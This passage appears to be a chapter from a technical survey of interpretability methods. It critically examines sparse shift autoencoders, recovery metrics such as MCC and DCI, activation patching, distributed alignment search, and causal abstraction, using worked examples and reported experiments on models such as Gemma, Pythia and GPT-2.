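If a layer has one correct list of features, a method that returns a different list in each run cannot reliably find it, although a single run could be right by luck. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends reporting stability across seeds for this reason, and treating SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition.

Even if every training run of an SAE finds the same features, the network may not compute with them. Principal component analysis gives the same directions each time it is run on the same activations, provided that no two components have equal variance. But it chooses those directions to be at right angles and to capture the variance of the data, which gives no reason to think that the network uses them. Training an SAE to produce sparse codes can likewise lead every run to the same wrong features. If trees and sidewalks always appeared together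 and in the same proportion, every run could learn one feature for both, even if later layers used them separately.

A stable feature may also be irrelevant to the output. An ordinary SAE learns from activations alone, so it could reliably find the copied opinion in the disconnected units described earlier.

Gerasimov and colleagues provide some evidence that a feature's stability is related to whether the network uses it. Removing stable features from the SAE's reconstruction before putting it back into GPT-2 made the model's predictions much worse than removing four times as many unstable ones. They also trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, where few features were stable, although many still received plausible descriptions. Stability was therefore evidence of a failure that was not apparent from the descriptions. But removing a group of features shows only that the network needs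 the information they carry together. The network may not use each feature as a separate variable, since another set of directions spanning the same space could carry the same information.

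## Can pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts single those concepts out?

An SAE has to account for everything in a single activation vector. Subtracting the vectors of two texts removes whatever the texts share, which can leave much less to explain. Joshi and colleagues use this idea in the sparse shift autoencoder. In their example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" each express five concepts (a judgement, a colour, a shape, a texture and an object), but differ only in judgement, colour and texture. Other pairs might differ only in colour, or in shape and texture. Without labels for these changes, the autoencoder is trained to find one set of directions that can account for every difference, using as few of them as possible for each pair.

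### From differences to a linear map

Let z be a text's embedding at the last layer and c the list of its concept values. The first assumption is that the network encodes concepts linearly, so z = Ac, where each column of A is the direction for one concept. For a second text with embedding z̃ and concepts c̃,

z̃ − z = A(c̃ − c).

Concepts with the same value in both texts contribute nothing to the difference. Let V be the set of concepts that change in at least one pair, and let A_V be the columns of A for those concepts. If δ lists the changes in these concepts for a given pair, the difference for that pair is A_V δ.

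A language model may encode far more concepts than it has coordinates, in which case A has no inverse. The second assumption is that different changes δ produce different values of A_V δ, which is weaker than assuming A is invertible. It can hold only if the number of varying concepts does not exceed the number of coordinates. The third assumption is that the changes in the data span all the dimensions of δ.

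The autoencoder has a linear encoder R and a linear decoder Q, with one feature for each concept in V. If it reconstructs every difference exactly, then QRA_V δ = A_V δ for every δ in the data. Because these changes span the space, QRA_V = A_V. Writing L for the inverse of RA_V gives

Q = A_V L, with features equal to L⁻¹δ.

This is the first proposition. Perfect reconstruction recovers the changes up to an unknown invertible matrix L, which may blend them.

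### Why the sparsest account separates the concepts

The second proposition adds a sparsity constraint, which requires that the average number of nonzero features not exceed the average number of concepts that actually change. Given one further assumption, L can then only reorder and rescale the concepts.

Suppose sentiment changes by s and topic by t. Only sentiment changes in a third of the pairs, only topic changes in another third, and both change in the rest. The true account has (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1.33 nonzero entries on average. A rival with features u₁ = s + t and u₂ = t has one nonzero entry when only sentiment changes and two otherwise, so its average is (1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1.67.

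The general proof works the same way. Since L is invertible, each concept can be matched with a different feature that contains it, and that feature is nonzero whenever the concept changes. If the feature also contains a second concept, it is also nonzero in pairs where only the second concept changes, which raises the average.

Such pairs have to exist, and the fourth assumption guarantees them. If S is the set of concepts that change in a given pair, then for every concept k in V,

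⋃ {S : k not in S} = V without k.

For any two varying concepts, some pairs must differ in the first but not the second. A pair can still differ in many concepts. With ten concepts, every pair could differ in nine, as long as each concept stays the same in some pairs.

The fourth assumption also requires the changes within each set S to have a continuous distribution, so that they almost never cancel. Suppose that whenever sentiment and topic change together, they change by the same amount. The features s − t and t then have one, two and one nonzero entries in the three kinds of pair, which makes them as sparse on average as the true account. This is a concern for text because many concepts, such as whether a word is French, have only a few possible values. Joshi and colleagues list a finite set of possible changes among the cases that violate the assumption. But the assumption is stronger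 than necessary. If both concepts change by one unit, in all combinations of directions equally often, the features s − t and t average 1.5 nonzero entries across the three kinds of pair, and the true account is again the sparsest.

If sentiment and topic always change together, sparsity can't separate them, because every pair has two nonzero entries under both the true features and almost any two blends of them. If they also change in a fixed proportion, a single feature can represent both. Sparsity also fails if topic sometimes changes alone but sentiment never does. Writing s for sentiment and t for topic, the features s and s + t are then as sparse as s and t.

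The guarantee also depends on how many concepts vary and how many change in an average pair, and nobody knows either number for ordinary text. In practice, Joshi and colleagues limit the sum of the features' absolute values instead of the number of nonzero entries. They choose the limit that gives the most similar results across random seeds.

### Reading a concept and steering it

To steer a model with one of these features, a researcher adds the matching column of Q to an embedding. If L only reorders and rescales, that column is a multiple of one concept's direction, so the embedding changes as if only that concept had changed. If L is an arbitrary invertible matrix, column k is

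Σⱼ Lⱼₖ aⱼ,

where aⱼ is the direction for concept j. Adding it can change every concept in V. To undo the blend, the researcher would need further pairs that each differ in a single known concept.

The rival features u₁ = s + t and u₂ = t show how misleading this can be. They reconstruct a difference as

a_s s + a_t t = a_s u₁ + (a_t − a_s)u₂.

The second feature tracks topic perfectly, but its steering vector, a_t − a_s, also lowers sentiment. The first feature's vector changes only sentiment, even though the feature itself tracks a blend. A researcher who checked only what each feature responds to would therefore choose the wrong one for steering.

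### Tests of the sparse shift autoencoder

As in many of the earlier experiments, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures recovery. It is the highest average absolute correlation between features and true variables over all one-to-one pairings, so recovery up to permutation and scaling gives a score of 1.

On artificial data with three to ten concepts, the sparse shift autoencoder scored at least 0.99, and an affine baseline scored between 0.77 and 0.87. Joshi and colleagues then tested the autoencoder on last-layer embeddings from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. On data sets of word pairs that differed in language, in gender, or in either or both, it scored between 0.89 and 0.91, and Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, scored between 0.84 and 0.86. The gap was largest on a data set with correlated changes from English to French and from English to German, where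 the sparse shift autoencoder scored 0.90 and Gemma Scope scored 0.58.

That advantage did not carry over to Pythia-70M, where the same comparison gave 0.71 against 0.70 for a public SAE. On prompts about refusal, Gemma's scores were 0.62 and 0.61. Only one concept changes in several of the data sets, so a high score on them is weak evidence that the method can separate concepts.

MCC scores were between 0.93 and 0.99 with exactly as many features as varying concepts, but fell to between 0.69 and 0.76 with more features. The codes with more features still steered embeddings closer to their targets, and Joshi and colleagues conclude that a higher MCC need not mean better steering.

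Their steering vectors did transfer well. A vector for English to French, learned from words for people and occupations, also worked on words for household objects, where vectors from SAEs did no better than simple baselines. In another test, they added a vector for female gender while Gemma completed sentences such as "The CEO of the tech startup announced". Female pronouns became common, but the chief executive also resigned, retired or otherwise left in nine of the twelve steered continuations of that sentence, and in none of the three unsteered ones. The vector may contain something besides gender, or Gemma may itself associate female executives with resignation, in which case even a perfectly selective vector would have side effects.

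### How recovery scores mislead

In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) reviewed 62 conference papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA, 25 of which relied on MCC. They show that MCC can be high when recovery has failed.

Correlation between variables can raise the MCC even when the units separate them no better. In the two-microphone example, the blended units are u₁ = 0.7s₁ + 0.3s₂ and u₂ = 0.2s₁ + 0.8s₂. If both sources have variance one and speech and music are independent, the MCC is already 0.94. If their correlation is 0.9, the same blend scores 0.99. The one-to-one pairing also ignores variables left without a partner, so a code that keeps one variable out of ten can score 1.

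Chance can also raise the score, because with m features and n examples, some feature will correlate with each variable by luck. The expected score for noise grows roughly as √(2 log m / n). Joshi, Saulus and colleagues advise against trusting MCC when m is more than a tenth of n, and report a score of 0.83 for noise with half as many features as examples. That figure must come from a very small sample, because the formula gives only 0.11 for 500 features and 1,000 examples. For 2,000 features and the 100 to 200 word pairs in the sparse shift experiments, it gives 0.3 to 0.4. Luck can't explain scores near 0.9, but a score of 0.5 is not far above what noise would produce.

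Other scores have different weaknesses. R², the share of the variance in the true variables that a linear map from the features explains, is robust to both correlation and noise. But it is just as high for a linear blend as for separated variables, so it can test only the first proposition. A third family, called DCI, trains a predictor of each variable and records how much each feature contributes. If Pᵢⱼ is the share of feature i's importance that belongs to variable j, the feature's disentanglement is

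Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ,

with logarithms to the base of the number of variables. It is 1 if the feature helps to predict only one variable and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. Completeness is the same calculation for a variable across features, and informativeness measures how well all the features together predict it. Disentanglement can be too generous to wide codes like those of SAEs. For one linear blend, it rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 features per variable to about 0.80 with ten.

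### Four labelled concepts

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, compared recovery scores with steering. They used a grammar to generate about 380,000 sentences, each labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is labelled active, present, positive and science. By repeating some sentences, they could set the correlation between positive sentiment and science anywhere from 0 to 1. They trained linear probes and several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

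Their version of MCC avoids the two main problems. They used the training sentences to choose the best feature for each concept, then measured that feature's correlation with the concept on about 1,000 separate sentences in which the concepts were unrelated.

Probes, which learn from labels, had the highest scores until the training correlation reached 0.9. Sparse shift autoencoders were best or nearly best among the methods without labels, followed closely by TopK SAEs. The sparse shift autoencoders' MCC stayed level even at a correlation of 1, which Mueller and colleagues say the theory predicts. But at that correlation science and positive sentiment always change together, which the fourth assumption rules out, so the steady score needs another explanation.

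Disentanglement and informativeness were high for every kind of SAE, but completeness was low. Most features responded to one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and probes typically needed about ten features to predict it well. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected steering to be selective, even if it sometimes failed to change the target concept.

They steered by setting a concept's best feature to five times its highest value in training. Probes on the last layer then measured the change in the log-odds of every concept value. If Δᵢⱼ is the effect on value j of steering the feature for value i, the two scores are

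selectivity = |Δᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Δᵢⱼ| and independence = |Δᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Δⱼᵢ|,

where j runs over the values of the other concepts. A selectivity of 1 means that the intended effect is as large as all the unintended ones combined. These are the averages:

| Type of SAE | Correlation in training | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Gemma | Selectivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
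| ReLU (standard) | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU (standard) | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

Every average selectivity is below 1. Each denominator sums seven to nine values, so a selectivity of 0.37 means that a typical unintended effect was roughly a third as large as the intended one. Some features did much better, with selectivity as high as 1.29. But the sparse shift autoencoder, the only one of the three with a guarantee designed for steering, was less selective on average than TopK in all four comparisons.

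Features that detect a concept may differ from those that control it, so Mueller and colleagues repeated the test with features chosen for their estimated effect on the probes. These features had larger and slightly less selective effects. Interactions between features don't explain the results either, because the effect of steering two features at once was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (R² of at least 0.98). So two features can act without interfering with each other even though each changes several concepts.

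As with the resigning executives, some side effects could arise because the network itself links one concept to another in later layers. This is possible for the standard and TopK SAEs, which Mueller and colleagues trained on a middle layer. It can hardly explain the sparse shift results, because those features come from the last layer, which the probes also use, so the steering vectors must have pointed partly towards other concepts. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since the data don't clearly meet its assumptions. The labelled concepts have only a few values each, and two random sentences also differ in their nouns, verbs and other details, so many more than four concepts vary.

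### Starting from behaviour

Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, in *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, look for pairs in a different way. Suppose a language model reads short biographies and judges whether each person earns a six-figure salary. It usually answers yes for lawyers and no for painters, but for accountants the answer depends on gender. This gives four classes of behaviour: high-earning occupations, low-earning occupations, men in middle-earning occupations, and women in middle-earning occupations. The last two classes differ only in gender, and changing only the occupation can move a person from a middle-earning class to the high-earning one.

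The method assumes that, for every concept, there are two classes where changing that concept alone is enough to move a text from one to the other. It also assumes that the log-odds of the classes are linear in the concepts. It compresses the last-layer activations into a few coordinates that predict the class, which recovers the concepts up to a linear map, by the argument used for next-token prediction. For each pair of classes, training then searches for a text from each whose coordinates differ in only one place. Goyal and colleagues prove that this second step recovers the concepts up to permutation and scaling. Unlike the sparse shift autoencoder, which is given its pairs and can work with changes in many concepts, this method finds its own pairs but needs them to differ in just one concept. It also ignores concepts that don't affect the chosen behaviour.

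Goyal and colleagues tested their method on real biographies, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B, and got an MCC of 0.81. The MCC was 0.54 without the one-change constraint and 0.51 for features from public SAEs. Disentanglement was 0.86 for their method and 0.76 for the SAE features, even when they used the labels to pick the best SAE feature for each concept. However, they generated the behaviour classes from the labelled gender and occupation, not from Llama's answers. The result therefore concerns attributes of people that Llama's activations encode, and doesn't show that Llama uses those attributes to judge salaries.

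Goyal and colleagues also studied Llama's real refusals, sorting prompts into three classes by the probability of refusal. Three classes have only two independent log-odds, so they can determine at most two concepts. The method produced two coordinates, which they interpret as harmfulness and topic. Harmful, harmless and merely harmful-sounding prompts formed groups that lined up with the axes. Training rewards this alignment, so it is only weak evidence that Llama's refusals depend on these two concepts. They left steering to future work, so they did not test whether changing either coordinate alone would make Llama refuse more or less often.

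## Does activation patching supply the interventions the theorems require?

An experimenter who patches activations has far more control than the analyst in the theorems about interventions. The experimenter can choose which activation values to overwrite and can run the same text with and without the change. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) draws a similar contrast between causality research, which usually treats interventions as data sets from different environments, and interpretability research, which intervenes on the model itself.

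Experimenters have this control over the activations, which correspond to the observations in the theorems. In the theorems, an intervention changes a hidden variable, and the change then passes through the mixing function. A patch instead overwrites that function's output, and the experimenter examines the effect on later layers.

### One activation, two variables

Suppose a layer has two activations, a₁ and a₂, and the network's own variables at that layer are v₁ and v₂, with

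a₁ = (v₁ + v₂)/√2 and a₂ = (v₁ − v₂)/√2.

On real inputs, each variable is 0 or 1. The base run, which the experimenter will patch, has v = (1, 0), so both activations are about 0.71. The source run, which supplies the new values, differs only in v₁. It has v = (0, 0), so both activations are 0.

Patching a₁ alone gives the activations (0, 0.71). Solving for the variables gives v₁ = 0.5 and v₂ = −0.5. The patch has changed both variables, even though v₂ has the same value in both runs, and no input produces the resulting state.

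The problem may not be visible in the output. If the later layers compute y = v₁ + v₂, the patch changes y from 1 to 0, as setting v₁ to 0 would. An experimenter who looked only at y could conclude that a₁ carries v₁.

Patching both activations would give a natural state, but it copies every variable, so a source with v = (0, 1) would change v₂ as well. To change v₁ alone, the experimenter has to patch along the direction (1, 1)/√2 in activation space, which requires already knowing how the variables are mixed. In the theorems, that mixing is what single-variable interventions are used to identify. The theorem of Lee and colleagues for interventions with several targets doesn't help either, because it requires some environment that targets v₁ but not v₂, and patching either activation generally changes both.

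### Causes, natural states and variety

Patching does better at cutting a variable off from its causes. Once the experimenter overwrites an activation, the earlier layers no longer affect it, so the patch is a perfect intervention on that activation. Adding a steering vector is a weaker intervention, because the activation still depends on the earlier layers and only shifts by a constant. It resembles an intervention that changes only a variable's noise, from which an analyst can learn nothing about the arrows in the causal graph.

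A perfect intervention on an activation may still be an imperfect intervention on a variable, because the network can hold the same information somewhere else. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) mentions backup components that become active only when an experimenter disturbs another component.

Most of the theorems also assume that the hidden variables have independent noise terms, so that any dependence between them comes from the arrows. This is implausible within one layer. The variables there can't influence each other, because the network computes them all from the previous layer, but they all depend on the same text. If favourable film reviews are more often about comedies, opinion and genre will be correlated in the activations without an arrow between them.

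The theorems also assume that the mixing function stays the same after an intervention, so every observation is one that the mixing function can produce. A patch can create activations that no text would produce, and later layers may respond to them in ways that play no part in the network's normal operation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) is about this problem.

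*Equilibrium Causal Games* (2026) addresses how varied interventions must be in linear systems whose hidden variables may influence each other in loops. When the mixing is unknown and the graph is general, the interventions must target all but one of the variables. Even if a researcher patches every activation in a layer with values from thousands of texts, the patches meet this requirement only if they separately target that many variables.

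Random patches can also be uninformative. Suppose v₁ and v₂ are independent, and the experimenter somehow replaces only v₁, using its value in a randomly chosen text. The activations then have the same distribution as before, so comparing the distributions gives no information. The experimenter would need to draw the source texts from a different distribution, for instance by using only unfavourable reviews.

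### Learning which direction to patch

Atticus Geiger, Zhengxuan Wu and others developed distributed alignment search (DAS) in 2023 to solve the problem of mixed coordinates. DAS learns the direction to patch using interchange interventions, which compare a patched network with a candidate algorithm.

Makelov and colleagues used it on the task that Chen and colleagues studied, in which GPT-2 reads a sentence about two people, one of them named twice, and finishes it with the other name. A possible algorithm first works out whether the repeated name comes first or second, then predicts the other name. To look for the position variable, the researcher takes pairs of sentences and runs the algorithm on each base sentence with the position from the source sentence. The algorithm's answer becomes the label for that pair. If h_b and h_s are the activation vectors in the base and source runs, DAS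 patches the base run to

h_b + (d·(h_s − h_b)) d,

where d has length one, and adjusts d by gradient descent until the network's outputs match the labels. DAS can also learn a subspace with several dimensions. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the patched network gives the algorithm's answer.

The labels are a form of supervision that the theorems do not require. A researcher using DAS must propose the variable in advance and specify how the output should depend on it.

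Even with labels, the pairs must be varied enough. In the two-variable example, where y = v₁ + v₂, a researcher looking for v₁ might use pairs that differ only in v₁. Patching a₁ would then match all the labels, as would patching along the true direction for v₁. Adding a pair with base v = (1, 0) and source v = (0, 1) rules out a₁ and leaves only the correct direction. Replacing v₁ should change the output to 0, but a₁ is 0.71 in both runs, so patching it leaves the output at 1. The sparse shift autoencoder has no labels but needs similar variation.

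### The dormant-pathway dispute

Makelov and colleagues argue that DAS can create a variable that the network doesn't normally use. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x) and y = 2h₂ + h₃.

Unit h₁ tracks the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. Unit h₂ would affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Only h₃ carries the input to the output.

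Patching from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes the hidden units to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 2·2 + 1 = 5. Copying h₃ would give the same output, but this patch leaves h₃ unchanged. It activates the dormant unit, h₂, because the disconnected unit, h₁, differs between the two runs.

They looked for the same effect in the smallest GPT-2. They trained two DAS directions for name position, one in an MLP layer, which processes each token position separately, and one in the residual stream, which is the running sum of the outputs of earlier components. A weight matrix converts the MLP layer's 3,072 hidden activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected. The table gives the average reduction in the log-odds of the correct name against the repeated one. A reduction of 100% would make the two names equally likely.

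| What they patched | Reduction in log-odds | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP direction an illusion because most of its effect depends on a part that does not affect the output by itself. They found such directions even after replacing the MLP weights with random numbers. But they judged the residual-stream direction faithful after further experiments on how later attention heads use it.

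In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that variation in a network's activations will rarely be confined to the dimensions that later layers read, so a good explanation can also include a disconnected part. Even h₃ in the small network has a disconnected part. They calculate that removing it reduces the patched output from 5 to 1.8, so the test would wrongly reject the unit that carries the signal.

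That calculation removes part of a direction, which leaves a vector of length less than one, so patching with it only partly overwrites the old value. Rescaling the vector to length one makes the output 5, and h₃ passes the test. The supposedly illusory direction also passes, because the network has a single output and only one direction in the hidden layer affects it. The test can't separate the two directions in this network, so it doesn't support either side.

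Wu and colleagues also interpret the GPT-2 results differently. They take an interchange accuracy of about 4%, in a model that does the task correctly over 90% of the time, as a failure to find the variable. They point out that a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would also be a reduction of about 50% in log-odds. But GPT-2 normally favours the correct name by about 33 to 1. A 46.7% reduction in log-odds would bring this down to roughly 6 to 1, which is a real effect even though the prediction stays the same.

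Wu and colleagues' criticism of another experiment is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues also used DAS to change factual answers, such as the city where a landmark stands, but trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Many directions could make a model return one particular answer, so success on the training pair is little evidence that any of them represents a location. In Wu and colleagues' own tests on names, DAS reached 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer, so the two groups agree on where DAS works.

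Makelov and colleagues disagree with the reply to their paper about what to call a pair of directions whose effects normally cancel. They accept that an MLP layer could contain such a pair as a real part of its mechanism, but they think this is unlikely because their argument predicts one in nearly every MLP layer between two components that communicate. They also concede that a rotation of the small network's hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction play the part of h₃. Their case for real networks therefore relies on treating components such as MLP layers as meaningful units. Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, is also a co-author of the conference version of their paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

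### When a part does more than the whole

In the GPT-2 experiment, both learned directions had a larger effect than the whole state that contained them. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base states, and w the gradient of the output with respect to the state. For small changes, patching along a direction d changes the output by approximately

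(w·d)(d·Δ).

The effects along a full set of perpendicular directions sum to w·Δ, the effect of copying the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the others together push the output the opposite way.

The two-variable example shows this if the later layers depend only on v₂, so that y = v₂. The base and source runs differ only in v₁, so copying the whole state has no effect on y. But patching a₁ alone changes y by −0.5, and patching a₂ alone changes it by +0.5.

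If θ is the angle between w and Δ, and is less than 90 degrees, the largest effect of any single direction is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times the effect of the whole state. The factor is 1.21 at 45 degrees and 1.5 at 60 degrees. The best direction lies halfway between w and Δ, so it isn't the direction in which the variable changes the state. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on film reviews with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, patching the last state before the output. The measured angle predicted a maximum of 3.14 times the whole-state effect, and DAS reached 3.0.

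They attribute most of the excess to the training objective. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the labelled answer becomes more probable. When they changed only the objective, to the squared error from the effect of replacing the whole input, the learned effects at the last state came close to that target across fourteen models. Within the network, cross-entropy DAS produced larger effects than whole-state patching at most sites, including some where copying the whole state had no significant effect.

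This is a reason to be cautious about Wu and colleagues' finding that DAS reached 13% accuracy in one part of an attention layer where copying the whole state scored 0%. They describe this as a new alignment, but it could also be an effect of training. Still, a direction can be correct even when patching it has a much larger effect than copying the whole state. If y = v₁ − v₂ and both variables rise by one between the runs, copying the whole state changes nothing, while a correct patch of v₁ raises the output by one. The difference shows only that a larger effect isn't better evidence for a direction.

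### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Judea Pearl's "ladder" sorts causal questions into three levels. For a model that sometimes refuses requests, an associational question is whether certain activations predict refusal. An interventional question is how often the model would refuse if someone overwrote those activations. A counterfactual question is about one particular case, such as whether the model would have refused a harmful prompt that it answered if those activations had been different.

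Joshi and colleagues place patching on the second level. They compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them, and found that about half could be read as claiming more than the method had established. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) is more explicit, stating that patching allows "definitive causal claims". Patching can justify such claims about the effect of the overwritten activations, but not the further claim that those activations are the mechanism.

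Researchers often overstate patching results by treating a sufficient component as necessary. Suppose two units, s and t, both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the network outputs the larger of their values. Patching s from a run with input 1 into a run with input 0 changes the output to 1, so s is sufficient. But patching s from the input-0 run into the input-1 run leaves the output at 1, because t is still 1, so s is not necessary. If the network output the smaller value instead, each unit would be necessary but not sufficient.

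Joshi and colleagues therefore endorse patching in both directions, from a run with the behaviour into one without it and vice versa. Even patching both ways wouldn't show that an explanation is unique. Yavuz found separate groups of neurons that could each flip the same answer, and testing one group gives no information about the other.

Some researchers now define "sufficient" and "necessary" by their experiments. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) calls a set of features sufficient if activating it improves reasoning in one language, and necessary if suppressing it harms reasoning in another. The paper states that these are not claims about logical or counterfactual necessity.

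### Can anyone verify a counterfactual about a network?

Joshi and colleagues go further, holding that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. In one of their examples, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the counterfactual question is what it would have predicted if its layer 5 activations had been those for "The Colosseum is in".

Pearl's procedure for answering counterfactual questions has three steps. Abduction infers the unobserved background conditions of the actual case, action changes the variable in question, and prediction works out the result with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching performs only the action step, because it lacks the structural causal model that the other two steps require.

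This is a serious obstacle for a system with unrecorded noise, such as a patient who took a drug and recovered, because nobody can return the patient to the same condition and withhold the drug. But a trained network usually has no unrecorded noise. Tanyel and Ayvaz, for example, keep all their runs deterministic, so the text and the weights determine every activation. Abduction is trivial in this case, the weights provide the structural model, and running the later layers gives the prediction. If the model samples its answers at random, the researcher can record the random numbers and reuse them.

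The Eiffel Tower question therefore has an exact answer, which can be found with one patched run. Whether a component was necessary in a single case also has an exact answer. Joshi and colleagues express this as whether setting the component to zero would have changed the output for a given prompt, which an experimenter can test by running the network with that component set to zero. They leave open when patching coincides with counterfactual reasoning in transformers, but the two do coincide for fully specified changes to known components of a deterministic network.

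Their objection is stronger when the question is about a concept. "Would the model have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful?" doesn't specify any activations, so the researcher must decide which activations represent harmfulness, what values they would have had, and which other variables to hold fixed. In the two-variable example, the researcher can compute the effect of setting a₁ to 0, but needs to know how v₁ and v₂ are mixed to compute the effect of setting v₁ to 0.

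Even when the component is known, replacing it with zero, with its average or with its value on another text can give different results. Holding later attention patterns fixed can also change the result, and Tanyel and Ayvaz do this to measure how much of an effect passes through those patterns. Each of these interventions has an exact result, but they measure different effects.

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) treats the choice of variables more generally. It distinguishes an action in the world, a causal model, and an interpretation that matches actions to interventions in the model. For a patch, the action is overwriting a₁, and the doubtful step is interpreting this as an intervention on v₁. The paper also argues that identifiability isn't enough to make such an interpretation valid, and that there is no unique causal representation.

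### Using the theorems on activations

Joshi and colleagues list several recent attempts to apply identifiability theory to language model activations, including the temporal model of Song and colleagues, the sparse shift autoencoder, and the method of Goyal and colleagues. These rely on natural variation among texts, not on patches. Changing the text has the advantage of producing only states that the network reaches naturally, but a change of wording can affect many variables at once, and the researcher doesn't control which.

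A researcher could bring patching closer to what the theorems require by patching an early component on many texts, recording the activations at a later layer, and treating them as a data set from a new environment. Patching a different component, or taking the new values from different texts, would give another environment. The weights after the patched component stay the same, so if the later activations are a fixed mixture of the later variables, that mixture is the same in every environment.

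If the later variables follow a linear model, the researcher could then use Squires and colleagues' rank-one signature to check whether the patch changed a single variable that has no parents.

The patch on a₁ fails this check. Suppose v₁ and v₂ are now independent and continuous, with variances of 1 and 1/4, and the experimenter replaces a₁ with its value from a random text. The rows of the activations' precision matrix change from (2.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, 2.5) to (1.6, 0) and (0, 1.6). The difference between the two matrices has rank two. If the experimenter instead patched along the correct direction for v₁, using texts in which its variance was only 1/4, both rows of the difference would be (1.5, 1.5). The difference would then have rank one, and its rows would give the direction of v₁.

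## Can interventions show that a network runs one particular algorithm?

Activation patching can show that a direction in a network affects the output. Researchers often want to establish the stronger claim that the network follows a particular algorithm. Causal abstraction is a theory of what that claim means. Roughly, an algorithm abstracts a network if changing the algorithm's variables has the same effect on the output as making the corresponding changes to the network's activations.

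*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the theory with a task that psychologists give to children and animals. The participant sees two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Let l and r be the results for the left and right pairs, with +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. The answer is then l·r, where +1 means yes.

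To look for l and r in a layer, a researcher chooses an alignment map φ, which converts the activations h into new coordinates φ(h), and assigns separate coordinates to l and r. An interchange intervention on l has four steps:

1. Run the network on a base input and a source input.
2. Convert both activation vectors with φ.
3. Copy the coordinates for l from the source into the base.
4. Convert the result back with φ⁻¹ and run the remaining layers.

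The corresponding change to the algorithm takes l from the source and keeps r from the base. If both pairs in the base match but the left pair in the source doesn't, the patched network should output "no".

The exact condition for an abstraction is

τ(Run(Nᵢ)) = Run(A_ω(i)) for every allowed intervention i.

Nᵢ is the network after intervention i, ω(i) is the matching change to the algorithm A, and Run gives the values of all the variables. The function τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's.

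Researchers usually test a sample of interchange interventions, compare only the outputs of the network and the proposed algorithm, and report the share that match as the interchange intervention accuracy. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) takes a high score to mean that the network faithfully implements the algorithm.

### A perfect score without the algorithm

A variation on an example from Geiger and colleagues shows how a perfect score can be misleading. Suppose a hidden layer has two units, u₁ and u₂. Unit u₁ equals l but has no outgoing weights. Earlier layers compute the final answer, l·r, directly from the four objects and store it in u₂, which the output copies. No unit holds r, and no later layer combines two comparisons.

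Let φ(u₁, u₂) = (u₁, u₁u₂), except that u₂ stays unchanged when u₁ = 0. Since l·l·r = r, the new coordinates are exactly l and r. If both pairs in the base input match, the activations and the new coordinates are both (1, 1). Copying l = −1 from a source input changes the new coordinates to (−1, 1), which φ⁻¹ converts into the activations (−1, −1). The network then answers no, which matches the algorithm's output. The same calculation works for every base and source, so the accuracy is 100%. But the multiplication that changed u₂ happened in φ⁻¹, which is outside the network.

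Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task abstracts every network that solves it. This holds when φ can be any invertible function on each layer and the interventions use only values that arise from actual inputs.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with one hidden variable and a layer of two activations. If we number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, φ can send the activations for input n to the point (n, n). Each coordinate then identifies the input, so a lookup table can convert the first coordinate into the algorithm's variable, whatever that variable is.

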